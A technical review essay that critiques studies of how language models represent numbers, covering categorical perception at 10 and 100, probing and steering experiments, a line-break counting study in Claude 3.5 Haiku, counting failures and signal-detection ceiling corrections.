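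The spacing also depends on what the number refers to. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, had twelve models rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 1525 to 2524, once as years and once as plain numbers. For plain numbers, logarithmic distance predicted most models' ratings best. For years, the best predictor in most models was logarithmic distance measured from 2025, so years were harder to tell apart the farther they were from 2025 in either direction. Probes could recover this distance from the hidden states, and in the Qwen models it was clearest in the later layers.

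The researchers set the reference year to 2025 because estimating it from the ratings gave results they could not interpret. A separate search for the years each model distinguished most sharply gave relatively clear answers for five of the twelve models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. Efficient coding could also explain this pattern if recent years are the most common in the training text, since the finest distinctions would then fall near the present rather than at the smallest numbers. A first test would be to count how often each year occurs in that text.

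## Categorical perception at 10 and 100

In his March 2026 preprint (revised in April), Cacioli interprets the unusually long step from 9 to 10 as categorical perception. In categorical perception, an observer tells two stimuli apart more easily when they belong to different categories than when they are equally far apart within one category.

### The classical test

Alvin Liberman and colleagues at Haskins Laboratories established categorical perception in 1957 with synthetic speech. They changed one acoustic feature in equal steps, so that "ba" gradually became "da". When listeners labelled single sounds (identification), their answers switched abruptly at one point in the series. They were also better at distinguishing two sounds a fixed number of steps apart (discrimination) if the two had different labels.

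*Moving away from deficiency models* illustrates categorical perception with voice onset time, the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. This delay is around 0 milliseconds for "b" and 60 for "p", with the boundary between them at about 20. Listeners easily distinguish 10 from 30 milliseconds but have trouble distinguishing 40 from 60, although both pairs differ by 20 milliseconds.

The third part of the test compares the two tasks. A common discrimination task, ABX, plays sounds A and B and then repeats one of them, and the listener says which one it was. Suppose the listener remembers only the labels, and labels A as "b" with probability p₁ and B as "b" with probability p₂. If A and B get the same label, the listener has to guess. Working through the possible labels gives the expected share of correct answers:

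P = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)²

If listeners tell sounds apart only by their labels, two sounds that they call "b" 90% and 10% of the time should yield 82% correct answers in a discrimination test. For rates of 95% and 90%, the prediction is 50.1%, which is practically chance. In the strict version of categorical perception, discrimination matches these predictions exactly. *How musical experience affects tone perception efficiency* points out that listeners often do better than predicted within a category. They must therefore hear more than the labels. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, the classical pattern is more reliable for consonants than for vowels.

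In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) goes much further, arguing that the effect is largely an artifact of the task and that 50 years of research have produced little strong evidence for any form of it in speech. He thinks listeners encode sound mostly continuously and keep the fine detail. The artifact can arise in the ABX task because listeners must hold three sounds in memory, and labels are easier to remember than sounds. According to *Grouping in object recognition*, when listeners only have to say which of two fixed sounds they heard, the just-noticeable difference is far smaller and no longer depends on where the category boundary lies.

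Cacioli credits McMurray with a strict test in which discrimination has to exceed the prediction from identification. In the classical version, however, better discrimination than predicted counts against categorical perception, because it means the observer has more information than the labels provide. Cacioli could not run the comparison because the models made almost no errors. His main claim concerns the hidden states alone, which he considers sufficient evidence of categorical structure even if a model cannot report the category. For speech, by contrast, McMurray argues that the encoding is continuous and the categorical pattern comes from the task.

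### Why trained networks stretch space at a boundary

The theory behind the claim about hidden states comes from work on networks that learn to sort stimuli. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, start from the fact that a noisy network makes most of its mistakes near a boundary, where a small error in representing the stimulus can change the answer. Far from the boundary, the same error does no harm. For a large network, they express the cost of an imprecise code as

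cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] · p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how common stimulus x is. F_cat measures how sharply the probability of belonging to a category changes around x, and F_code measures how sharply the network's activity changes there, relative to its noise. To keep the cost low with limited precision, the network should make F_code large where F_cat is large. This connects directly to psychophysics, because an ideal observer of the network's activity would distinguish two stimuli a small distance δx apart with

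d′ = |δx| · √F_code(x)

One of their simulations has two normally distributed categories centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. For two categories, F_cat is P′² / [P(1 − P)], where P is the probability that a stimulus belongs to the first category and P′ is the slope of P. F_cat is 4 at the boundary and 0.28 at a distance of 1 from it. If F_code equaled F_cat, d′ for equally spaced stimuli would be about 3.8 times as high at the boundary as at that distance.

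They tested the idea on networks trained to recognise images. In one series of images, a handwritten 4 gradually became a 9. Before training, the distance between the network's responses to neighbouring images was about the same along the whole series. After training, this distance peaked where the network's answer switched from "4" to "9", and the peak was more pronounced in deeper layers.

In another series, which turned dogs into cats and back, they also measured how much the images themselves differed. The images differed most where a dog's tongue began to stick out. The early layers also peaked there, while the last layer peaked at the boundary between cats and dogs. Without this measurement, one could have mistaken the peak in the early layers for an effect of learning.

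The theory does not transfer to digit counts without further assumptions. In *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that the categories overlap, so that some stimuli are ambiguous, but no whole number is ambiguous between one digit and two. Language models learn to predict the next token, so digit count is relevant only as far as it helps with that. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also find that F_cat can peak near the boundary instead of exactly at it.

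### The experiment with six models

Cacioli tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, as well as the base version of Llama-3-8B. He used the 17 numbers from 4 to 20 for the boundary at 10, and 13 values from 70 to 130 for the boundary at 100. He averaged the hidden states over four carrier sentences and measured cosine distances.

He compared these distances with five templates. In the table, the multiplicative template doubles the distance across the boundary, as an example:

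| Template | 4 and 9 | 9 and 10 | 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic plus a boost of 1.0 across the boundary | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic, multiplied across the boundary | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Category only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The main test compared the first two. For each model he had chosen a set of primary layers, 15 to 23 of them, and the boosted template had the higher rank correlation at every one. The gains below are averages over these layers:

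| Model | Gain in correlation at 10 | Gain in correlation at 100 | Extra variance explained by the boundary at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.023 | 0.319 | 5.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 26.7% |

The same template did best at 10 when he used Euclidean distances. As controls, he placed a boundary at 15 in the numbers from 11 to 19, and another at 150 in the range from 130 to 170. At 15, the boosted template did worse than the logarithmic one in all six models. At 150, it did slightly better, by 0.012 to 0.042, which he thinks may be an after-effect of the boundary at 100.

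The control at 15 is useful but not an exact match, because the numbers from 11 to 19 span a ratio of 1.7, while those from 4 to 20 span a ratio of 5. If hidden-state distances don't grow exactly with the logarithm, the misfit will be larger over the wider range, and a boundary term can absorb some of it.

### What the boosted template predicts

A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so the size of the boost matters only if it changes the order. Between 4 and 20, the largest logarithmic distance within a category is 0.81, for 4 and 9. The smallest distance across the boundary is 0.11, for 9 and 10, and the boost raises it to 1.11. The template therefore ranks every cross-boundary pair above every within-category pair, and any boost above 0.71 would produce the same ranks. The same holds at 100, where the largest distance within a category is smaller.

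The boosted template is an extreme hypothesis because it puts 9 and 10 farther apart than 4 and 9 or 10 and 20, a consequence the preprint does not discuss. The measured steps suggest a much smaller effect. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average of the others. Since the others average 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 10 would be 0.14 to 0.23, which implies a boost of about 0.04 to 0.12. This conversion is rough, because distances in thousands of dimensions do not add up as they do along a line. The boosted template can still fit the data better than the logarithmic one if its exact prediction is wrong, as long as the logarithmic prediction is further off. In defence of the boost, Cacioli says he set it in advance instead of fitting it to the data. That protects the comparison from overfitting, but it also means that the gain does not measure the size of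 the boundary effect.

The two templates also agree on most pairs. The purely logarithmic template already gives a random cross-boundary pair a larger distance than a random within-category pair 92% of the time for the numbers 4 to 20, and 91% of the time for 70 to 130 in steps of five. The gain therefore comes mainly from cross-boundary pairs close to the boundary, such as 9 and 10 or 8 and 11.

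The gains at 100 are several times those at 10. Cacioli attributes this to a larger break in the input, since both character count and token count change at 100. This explanation fails for Llama-3. Its tokeniser encodes 99 and 100 as one token each, but the instruction-tuned version shows the largest increase, from 0.023 to 0.319. In the other models, the token count rises by one at both boundaries.

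A simpler explanation is that the logarithmic template fits badly between 70 and 130. Its best correlation there ranged from 0.14 to 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 between 4 and 20. The largest logarithmic distance is 0.62 in the upper range and 1.61 in the lower one, so a jump of the same absolute size would stand out more at 100. The larger gain is good evidence of a jump at 100, but weak evidence that it is wider than the one at 10.

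### The significance tests on pairs

The last column of the table comes from a regression. Cacioli first predicted the distances from the logarithmic template, then added a variable that is 1 for cross-boundary pairs and 0 for the others. Adding this variable significantly improved the fit at every primary layer of every model (F-test, p < 0.001).

The F-test treats the 136 pairs as 136 independent observations, but they come from only 17 numbers, each of which occurs in 16 pairs. Suppose that for the instruction-tuned Llama, the two predictors together explain 80% of the variance, 5 points of it due to the boundary. Then

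F = 0.05 / (0.20/133) = 33

which is far above the 5% threshold of about 3.9. With 17 independent observations, F would be 0.05 / (0.20/14) = 3.5, and the threshold would be 4.6. For Phi, with 27 points due to the boundary and 60% explained in total, F would be 9.3 even on the stricter count. The totals of 80% and 60% are assumptions, and 17 is only a rough stand-in for the true number of independent observations. The calculation does show that the larger effects would probably survive, while the p-values for Llama depend on ignoring the dependence.

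A permutation test would suit these data better. One could move the boundary to each of the 16 possible places between 4 and 20, repeat the regression, and check whether 10 gives the largest effect. The smallest possible p-value for one model would be 1/16, or about 0.06, so one would need more boundaries or a longer list of numbers to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

Cacioli also reports that the main direction of variation among neighbouring numbers turns by 82 to 90 degrees at 10 compared with other positions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees may reflect noise as easily as a change of representation.

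### Identification and logit differences

In the identification task, the models sorted the numbers from 4 to 20 under three wordings: "small" or "large", "single-digit" or "multi-digit", and "one digit" or "two digits". With the last wording, only Gemma and Qwen made the distinction. Gemma switched sharply at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama's answers shifted gradually without crossing 50%, and Mistral's and Phi's stayed flat. Cacioli calls the pattern in Gemma and Qwen classic categorical perception and the pattern in the others structural.

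The division is less firm than the labels suggest. Averaging probabilities over the two orders can hide a distinction when position bias is strong, as it was for Mistral. Gemma's boundary moved by more than two steps when the wording changed, and only Qwen's stayed in place under all three wordings. This is partly expected, since "small" and "large" don't have to meet at 10. Cacioli also found no relationship between how sharply a model identified the boundary and how strongly its hidden states showed it (a rank correlation of −0.14). But with six models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this result can't establish that the two are independent.

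In the discrimination task, the models said which of two numbers was larger. Four models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so Cacioli compared the sizes of the logit differences for cross-boundary and within-category pairs with similar ratios:

| Model | Across the boundary | Within a category | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 8.39 | 7.77 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.59 | 10.16 | 0.29 |
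| Gemma-2-9B | 8.63 | 8.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.94 | 20.70 | 0.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.55 |

The effect is significant for all models except Phi, whose hidden states show the largest boundary effect at 10. The increase is small relative to the logit difference in the four models that can do the task, from 1% in Qwen to 8% in Llama. If the 900 trials drew on the same 17 numbers, they must also have reused many pairs, so the p-values are again too low.

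The effect appeared at larger logarithmic distances, from 0.30 to 0.60, but not at the smallest, from 0.10 to 0.20. Cacioli explains that close pairs are close regardless of the boundary. But a constant boost should matter most for close pairs, since an extra 0.10 doubles a distance of 0.10 but adds only a sixth to a distance of 0.60. Human categorical perception also appears mainly between neighbouring stimuli. The pattern would be easier to explain if the models sometimes used length as extra evidence, since a two-digit number is always larger than a one-digit number. This would raise the logit difference whenever the lengths differ, without any stretching of the number scale, but it does not obviously explain why the closest pairs gain nothing.

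### Temperatures and invented words

The other two controls test what causes the jump. For temperatures, Cacioli used 18 values from −20 to 100°C and put the boundary between "cold" and "hot" at about 22°C. If a linguistic category were enough to cause a jump, one should appear there. But the boosted template did worse than the continuous one in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069. He concludes that a linguistic category alone is not enough in this setting, and acknowledges that "hot" and "cold" are vague.

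His argument requires that the input have no break at 22°C, and it has none there, since 21 and 23 both have two digits. But temperatures below zero have a minus sign, and the number of digits changes at −10, 10 and 100. If the hidden states jump at these places, many pairs within the "cold" category will be far apart. For example, −5 and 21 differ in sign and number of digits, while 21 and 23 differ in only one digit. A template with its only jump at 22°C would then fit badly even if the models did separate hot from cold a little, so the control can miss a modest effect of meaning.

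The preprint also leaves unclear which distances the boost was added to, because temperatures at or below zero have no logarithm and it does not give a replacement. A second range, from 35 to 51°C with an arbitrary boundary at 43°C, serves as a baseline with no real category boundary. The boosted template lost there by 0.054 to 0.065. For Qwen, it lost by 0.063 in this range but by only 0.009 at the hot/cold boundary. The two ranges differ in too many ways to call this a category effect, but the Qwen result is not clear evidence against one either. A better control would stay between 11 and 35°C, where every value has two digits and no minus sign.

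For the last control, Cacioli replaced the 17 numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". The boosted template gained nothing (−0.023 to +0.004) when the words came with no information about their order. When a preamble listed them in order, the template gained 0.004 to 0.017. He reads this as a weak categorical effect that real digits amplify.

The list has no category boundary between the sixth and seventh words, however, so the small gain may just mean that the continuous template did not fit perfectly. In that case, the gain is a baseline to subtract from the results for real numbers. The gain with ordered words was about half of the gain at 10 for the instruction-tuned Llama and for Qwen, and a sixteenth of it for Gemma. The preprint's summary, that the effect was 3 to 10 times smaller, fits only the base version of Llama.

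The boost also works differently for the invented words. Their continuous template is the difference in position, which runs from 1 to 16. If the boost was still 1.0, it moved each cross-boundary pair by only one position, whereas with real numbers it put all of these pairs at the top of the ranking. The boosted template could therefore gain or lose much less with invented words, regardless of the hidden states.

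### The string-distance objection

Best and Goldstone (2019), in *Bias to (and away from) the Extreme*, define categorical perception as better discrimination between categories "controlling for the physical differences between the objects". In speech experiments, the experimenter changes the sound in equal steps, so a jump in perception cannot come from a jump in the sound. Numbers from 4 to 20 rise in equal steps of value, but the model receives them as strings. The edit distance is 1 between 8 and 9, 2 between 9 and 10, and 3 between 99 and 100. A system that represented the differences between strings without stretching them would therefore also show a jump at 10 and 100.

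Edit distance and boundary crossing are almost the same variable in this experiment. At 10, 60 of the 66 pairs that cross the boundary have an edit distance of 2, while 61 of the 70 other pairs have an edit distance of 1. At 100, every pair that crosses the boundary has an edit distance of 2 or 3, and every other pair has 1 or 2. The controls also fit this explanation. Any two numbers from 11 to 19 differ in exactly one character, so a string code predicts no jump at 15. At 150, numbers on opposite sides never share a tens digit, but numbers on the same side sometimes do, which could explain the small positive gains there.

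Other work makes it plausible that language models encode numbers as strings of digits. Marjieh and colleagues found traces of edit distance in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and in several models' similarity ratings. Levy and Geva could read individual digits from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. None of the five templates in the categorical-perception study includes spelling.

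Cacioli does not dispute that the input jumps. He replies that this is a structural kind of categorical perception, in which a break in the input's format imposes categories that need not be learned. Besides the temperatures and the invented words, he cites the base version of Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states show the boundary about as clearly as those of the instruction-tuned version.

That comparison rules out instruction tuning as the source, but the base model had already learned from text. Cacioli himself attributes the boundary structure to the statistics of digit strings in that text, so the structure is learned. The reply also changes the definition of categorical perception. If any break in the input counts, so does the jump at the dog's tongue in the early layers of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's network. They used the distances between the images to exclude such jumps.

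The objection is strongest for the four models that split numbers into digits, and it needs a different form for Llama-3. Because 9 and 10 are each a single token for Llama-3, its jump can't be a direct copy of the input. The model can only have learned from text that 10 is longer than 9, or that the two occur in different contexts. For instance, English writers often spell out numbers below ten, so the numeral 9 may appear more often in lists, scores and dates than in ordinary sentences. Cacioli also notes that the jump doesn't require a change in token count, but he concludes that the change in characters is sufficient. This doesn't follow, since the model doesn't receive the characters as input.

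Cacioli suggests that the starting vectors already contain the break and that later layers amplify it, but he also reports that the boosted template's advantage is absent at early layers. That absence is expected in models that split numbers into digits. If the hidden state is read at the last digit, 9 and 19 have the same starting vector, because both end in the token "9". Their hidden states can differ only after a later layer has brought in information about the "1" in 19.

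### An experiment to separate the accounts

The steps from 9 to 10 and from 19 to 20 both have an edit distance of 2, but only the first changes the number of digits. The numbers 4 and 14 differ in length but have an edit distance of 1, as do the five other pairs from 5 and 15 to 9 and 19. As a first test, a regression on the existing data could use these cases to separate the effect of the boundary from that of edit distance, with the logarithm also included as a predictor.

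A stronger test would write the same quantities in several notations and measure the same steps. The accounts predict different results:

| What causes the jump | 9 to 10 | 19 to 20 | 09 to 10 | "nine" to "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the string | long | ordinary | ordinary | depends on spelling |
| Number of changed characters | long | long | long | depends on spelling |
| A category of one-digit quantities | long | ordinary | long | long |

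Only the last row would be categorical perception as Best and Goldstone define it. The number 10 might stand out in any notation because it is round and common, in which case the step from 10 to 11 should also be long. Numbers with a leading zero are unusual outside dates and times, so one would compare each step with its neighbours in the same notation.

The measurements should come from the hidden states. Cacioli proposes bringing accuracy below ceiling with harder questions that mix notations, such as whether nine or 12 is larger. That would make d′ measurable, but a wrong answer might reflect trouble with the notation more than closeness on the number scale. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that models answer questions that mix notations poorly, although probes can read the sizes of the numbers from the models' hidden states.

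An untrained copy of each model, with random weights and the same tokeniser, would test the structural account. In an untrained Llama-3, every number from 4 to 20 starts with its own random vector, so there is no reason for 9 and 10 to be farther apart than 8 and 9. In an untrained Mistral, the numbers from 10 to 19 share the preceding token "1", which could produce a jump without any learning. If the jump appeared in the untrained Mistral but not in the untrained Llama-3, the input format would be enough to explain it in Mistral, while in Llama-3 it would have to come from training.

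## Whether the model uses the geometry that is measured

A probe can read a property from hidden states even if the model makes no use of it. Take a model that has to answer "A" or "B". Each answer has its own fixed list of weights, w_A and w_B, and apart from a rescaling step, the model computes

logit difference = (w_A − w_B) · h

from the final hidden state h. If numbers lie in perfect order along a direction v that is perpendicular to w_A − w_B, moving h along v changes neither the logit difference nor the answer. At earlier layers, it is the remaining layers that determine which directions matter, but a structure there can be just as irrelevant to the answer.

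What an experiment can establish depends on what the experimenter does:

| What the experimenter does | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| Reads the hidden states with a probe or RSA | Presence: the information is there |
| Adds a direction, or swaps in the state from another stimulus | Sufficiency: this change is enough to alter the answer |
| Removes a direction or a component | Necessity: the model needs it for its usual answer, at least on these inputs |

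Negative results are harder to interpret. Steering may fail because the direction was wrong or the change was too small, and removing information may have no effect if the model also has it elsewhere.

### Steering along size and category

In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli used steering to test whether models rely on the logarithmic geometry. He fitted a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state, and took the probe's weights as the direction for size. He then added this direction at four doses, from 0.25 to 1, while the model answered 200 comparison questions, and recorded how much the probability of its answer changed. Ten random directions served as a baseline. The registered version used plain digits, on which the models were almost always right, so the results below come from a later, exploratory run with comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight":

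| Model and layer (of 32) | Mean change in probability | Ratio to random directions | Trend with dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 | steady |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.22 | flat |
| Mistral-7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 | steady |
| Mistral-7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 | flat |

The hidden states best match the logarithmic template at layers 23 and 22. The value for Llama's layer 23 is uncertain because the preprint's text gives 0.011 instead, compared with 0.009 for random directions. Those two figures do yield the ratio of 1.22. If they are right, the effect fell to about 40% of its early size, not 4%.

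The study of categorical perception repeated the test for the boundary at 10, in Llama-3-8B only. Here the probe separated one-digit from two-digit numbers, and Cacioli measured the change in confidence, the size of the logit difference:

| Layer | Change in confidence | Change with random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.621 | 0.009 | 70.1 |
| 8 | −0.242 | 0.006 | 43.6 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 10.8 |
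| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34.3 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12.1 |

The largest change is about 8% of this model's usual logit difference. Cacioli concludes from both studies that the layer with the clearest geometry is not the layer that drives the model's output, and that the geometry in the late layers has no causal effect.

The tables support this only in part. In the category study, layer 23 matches the template almost as well as the best layer does, yet steering there had three times the effect it had at layer 16 and 34 times that of a random direction. The preprint reports a drop of about 60-fold from layer 5 to layer 16, but its numbers give 34-fold, and 60-fold would fit layer 27. In the size study, Mistral's ratio hardly falls between the two layers, and its "early" layer is already 40% of the way through the model.

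Random directions are also a weak baseline, because in 4,096 dimensions their average absolute cosine with the direction that affects the answer most is only about 0.012. If the effect grows in proportion to the cosine, a direction needs a cosine of only 0.05 to reach a ratio of 4.07. With ten random directions, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the tested direction has a larger effect than all ten.

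### Problems with the direction

The size probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, and the category probe had only 17. With so few data points, countless sets of weights fit perfectly. The fitting method picks one with small weights, but the model may not use the direction those weights define. Cacioli acknowledges this and, as a check, requires the main direction of variation among the 26 hidden states to correlate with log size at 0.80 or more. But two directions can both put the numbers in order and still be perpendicular, for example if the model stores log size in two separate coordinates.

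The corresponding check in the category study has a confound. The main direction of variation correlated with category at 0.83 on average. If this is a rank correlation, like most others in the preprint, a direction that ordered the numbers from 4 to 20 by size, with no jump at 10, would give exactly the same value. Every two-digit number is larger than every one-digit number, so the "category direction" may largely be a size direction, and steering along it can't show that the model uses the boundary.

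A direction that works well for reading a property can also work poorly for changing it. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the best probe used the second coordinate only to cancel noise. Steering along that probe's weights would also change that coordinate, on which the classes don't differ, and so produce a hidden state typical of neither class.

A single straight direction may not capture how the model processes a number. Levy and Geva used probes and found digits arranged on circles, which a single direction cannot follow. Cacioli acknowledges that later layers may use size through several directions at once or nonlinearly, and that his test concerns sufficiency, not necessity.

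### Problems with comparing layers

In the category study, the dose depended on the probe. At full dose, the experiment added a vector of length |w|, where w is the probe's list of weights. If the probe gives exactly 0 for one-digit numbers and 1 for two-digit numbers, the two groups lie a distance of

G = 1/|w|

apart along its direction. The dose is then 1/G, and as a share of the gap it is 1/G². Suppose G is 0.5 at layer 5 and 5 at layer 23. The same nominal dose would be four times the gap at layer 5 and 4% of the gap at layer 23. These values are invented, but hidden states typically grow longer with depth, so the true doses could easily differ in this way. The effect of random vectors also fell from 0.009 to 0.001 between layers 5 and 27, as one would expect if the disturbances shrank. Dividing by the random effect corrects for some of this, which is a reason to give more weight to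 the ratio of 34 at layer 23 than to the small absolute change. A fairer experiment would set each dose to a fixed share of the gap.

Late steering also has fewer layers to act through, like the late injections of Hahami and colleagues. To compare two numbers, the model must carry information from their tokens to the token where its answer begins. Once the attention heads have done this, changing the hidden states at the number tokens has no effect, even if the model used the measured geometry a few layers earlier.

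The result also depends on which tokens receive the vector, which neither method description specifies. Adding the vector to every token would shift both numbers equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Adding it to only one number would give a clear prediction, since making "three dozen" larger should make the model choose it more often. The category study has no such prediction, so Cacioli can interpret a rise in confidence at layer 5 and a fall at layer 8 as opposite roles of the same direction. The rise and fall might equally be side effects of two poorly determined directions.

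*Confidence Without Cause* shows that an effect can depend on a narrow range of layers. In its Qwen model, a distracting cue lowered confidence, and disabling one attention head at layer 16 more than reversed the drop (a recovery of 1.85, where 1 is full recovery). Disabling the head with the same number gave a recovery of 0.54 at layer 15 and −0.05 at layer 17. An experiment that tests only a few layers can easily miss an effect this localized.

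Its controls were also stricter. Disabling four heads together gave a recovery of 1.87, while twenty random disturbances of equal length averaged 0.02. Intervening at a random place gave a recovery of up to 0.37, so comparing only against the random disturbances would have made the effect look more specific than it was. Accuracy on other questions barely changed (70.0% before and 71.3% after), so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

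In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along directions for psychological factors had erratic effects in early layers and its strongest effects in the middle and late ones, so early layers are not always the most responsive. The pattern in the two number studies may therefore be specific to their task or method.

### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

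Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced a geometric structure from its origin to the computation that uses it in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word still fits. None of these quantities appears in the input, which consists of tokens of varying length.

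When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line. The curve's components respond to wider ranges of counts as the counts grow, much as animals perceive large numbers more coarsely.

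To test for necessity, they removed these six dimensions at an early layer. Prediction became much worse only where the next token was a line break, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. To test for sufficiency, they took a line of 42 characters and replaced its average state μ₄₂ with the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Swapping only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Varying c gives the probability of a line break as a function of the represented count, which is close to a psychometric function. The replacement follows the curve, so it also avoids having to choose one straight direction.

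The curve serves a purpose in the next step, where attention heads compare the character count with the line width. Suppose that the model places count i and width k on a circle, at angles iθ and kθ. A head that rotates the counts by ε steps can score the match between them as

cos((i + ε − k)θ)

which peaks when the line is ε characters short of its limit. If both quantities lay on a straight line through zero, the head could only compute something like i · k, which keeps growing and has no peak at the limit. The actual curves are more complex than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this kind of rotation. One of them alone can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

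About 90% of the way through the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't, and on real text it predicted line breaks with a ROC area of 0.91. Clear geometry late in the model can therefore have the form that the final decision needs. However, the evidence for this last step mainly shows that the structure is present, and the researchers expect the full mechanism to be more complicated.

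The researchers also used their account to predict an illusion. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attend to "@@" in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose shifted these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 character pairs they inserted had only a moderate effect, and pairs that shifted the heads' attention more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

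The study refutes the general rule that clear geometry and the model's use of it occur at different depths, since the early layers have both. It does not directly contradict the steering results, because it concerns a different quantity and model, and its interventions on the character count were also in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that they, too, started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Claude's hidden states, but *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a reproduction with open models, found that several modern model families predict such line breaks reliably, while even the larger versions of GPT-2 do not.

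### Counts that are readable when the answer is wrong

Studies of counting errors, by contrast, show that models can fail to use information that a probe can read. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra tested two models with about 30 billion parameters. The models counted small numbers of items accurately but failed at larger ones, though a linear probe could still recover the count when the answer was wrong.

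The large counts were crowded together, however. The average hidden states of neighbouring large counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those of neighbouring small counts, so if the spread around them stayed the same, d′ between neighbours would fall by the same factor. A logarithmic scale alone could produce this crowding, because on such a scale 20 and 21 are 3.7 times closer together than 5 and 6. A probe trained to tell such close states apart may do so better than the model's own output weights.

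Bai and Mehrotra also suppressed parts of the late MLP blocks, which process each token separately. This raised accuracy on large counts by up to 20% and preserved accuracy on small counts. These blocks therefore contribute to the errors, but the improvement does not show that the model now uses the same direction as the probe. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* places the failure in single-digit counting at the output. The count remains readable through the final layer, but in directions that do not affect the digit scores, as in the example at the start of this section.

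In a smaller study, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models with 1 to 7 billion parameters how often a word occurred in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", although a probe predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer on. At layer 14, one MLP block changed the provisional answer from 12 to 8, and disabling the block changed the wrong output, so the block was necessary for that error. But each repetition also made the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have relied on prompt length instead. Adding varying amounts of unrelated text would separate count from length.

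In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters lists of 3 to 15 different items. Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list in one set of ten-item lists but on only 5% of eleven-item lists, where it usually gave an even number instead. When the models were wrong, probes on their hidden states still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the model's wrong answer succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time, so the hidden states were not just a noisy version of that answer.

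The researchers then tried to correct the errors on odd-length lists by reversing and halving the output of a late MLP block. This fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, which makes the same kind of error. Across all lists, it corrected 84 of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Steering along the differences between average hidden states fixed 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but in Gemma it reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists the model had previously counted correctly. An intervention that made odd answers more likely without improving the model's use of the count would produce the same trade-off.

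## Ceilings, chance performance and exclusion rules

Signal detection theory estimates sensitivity from errors, so it fails for an observer who makes none. If a model says "yes" on every signal trial and on no noise trial, z(H) and −z(F) are both infinite, and so is d′. Researchers usually get around this with the log-linear correction, which adds half a "yes" answer and one whole trial to each kind of trial:

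H = (hits + 0.5) / (signal trials + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (noise trials + 1)

With 50 signal and 50 noise trials, a flawless observer gets H = 50.5/51 = 0.990 and F = 0.5/51 = 0.010. The result grows with the number of trials:

| Trials of each kind | d′ with no errors | d′ with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 2.79 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| 500 | 6.18 | 5.84 |
| 5,000 | 7.44 | 7.15 |

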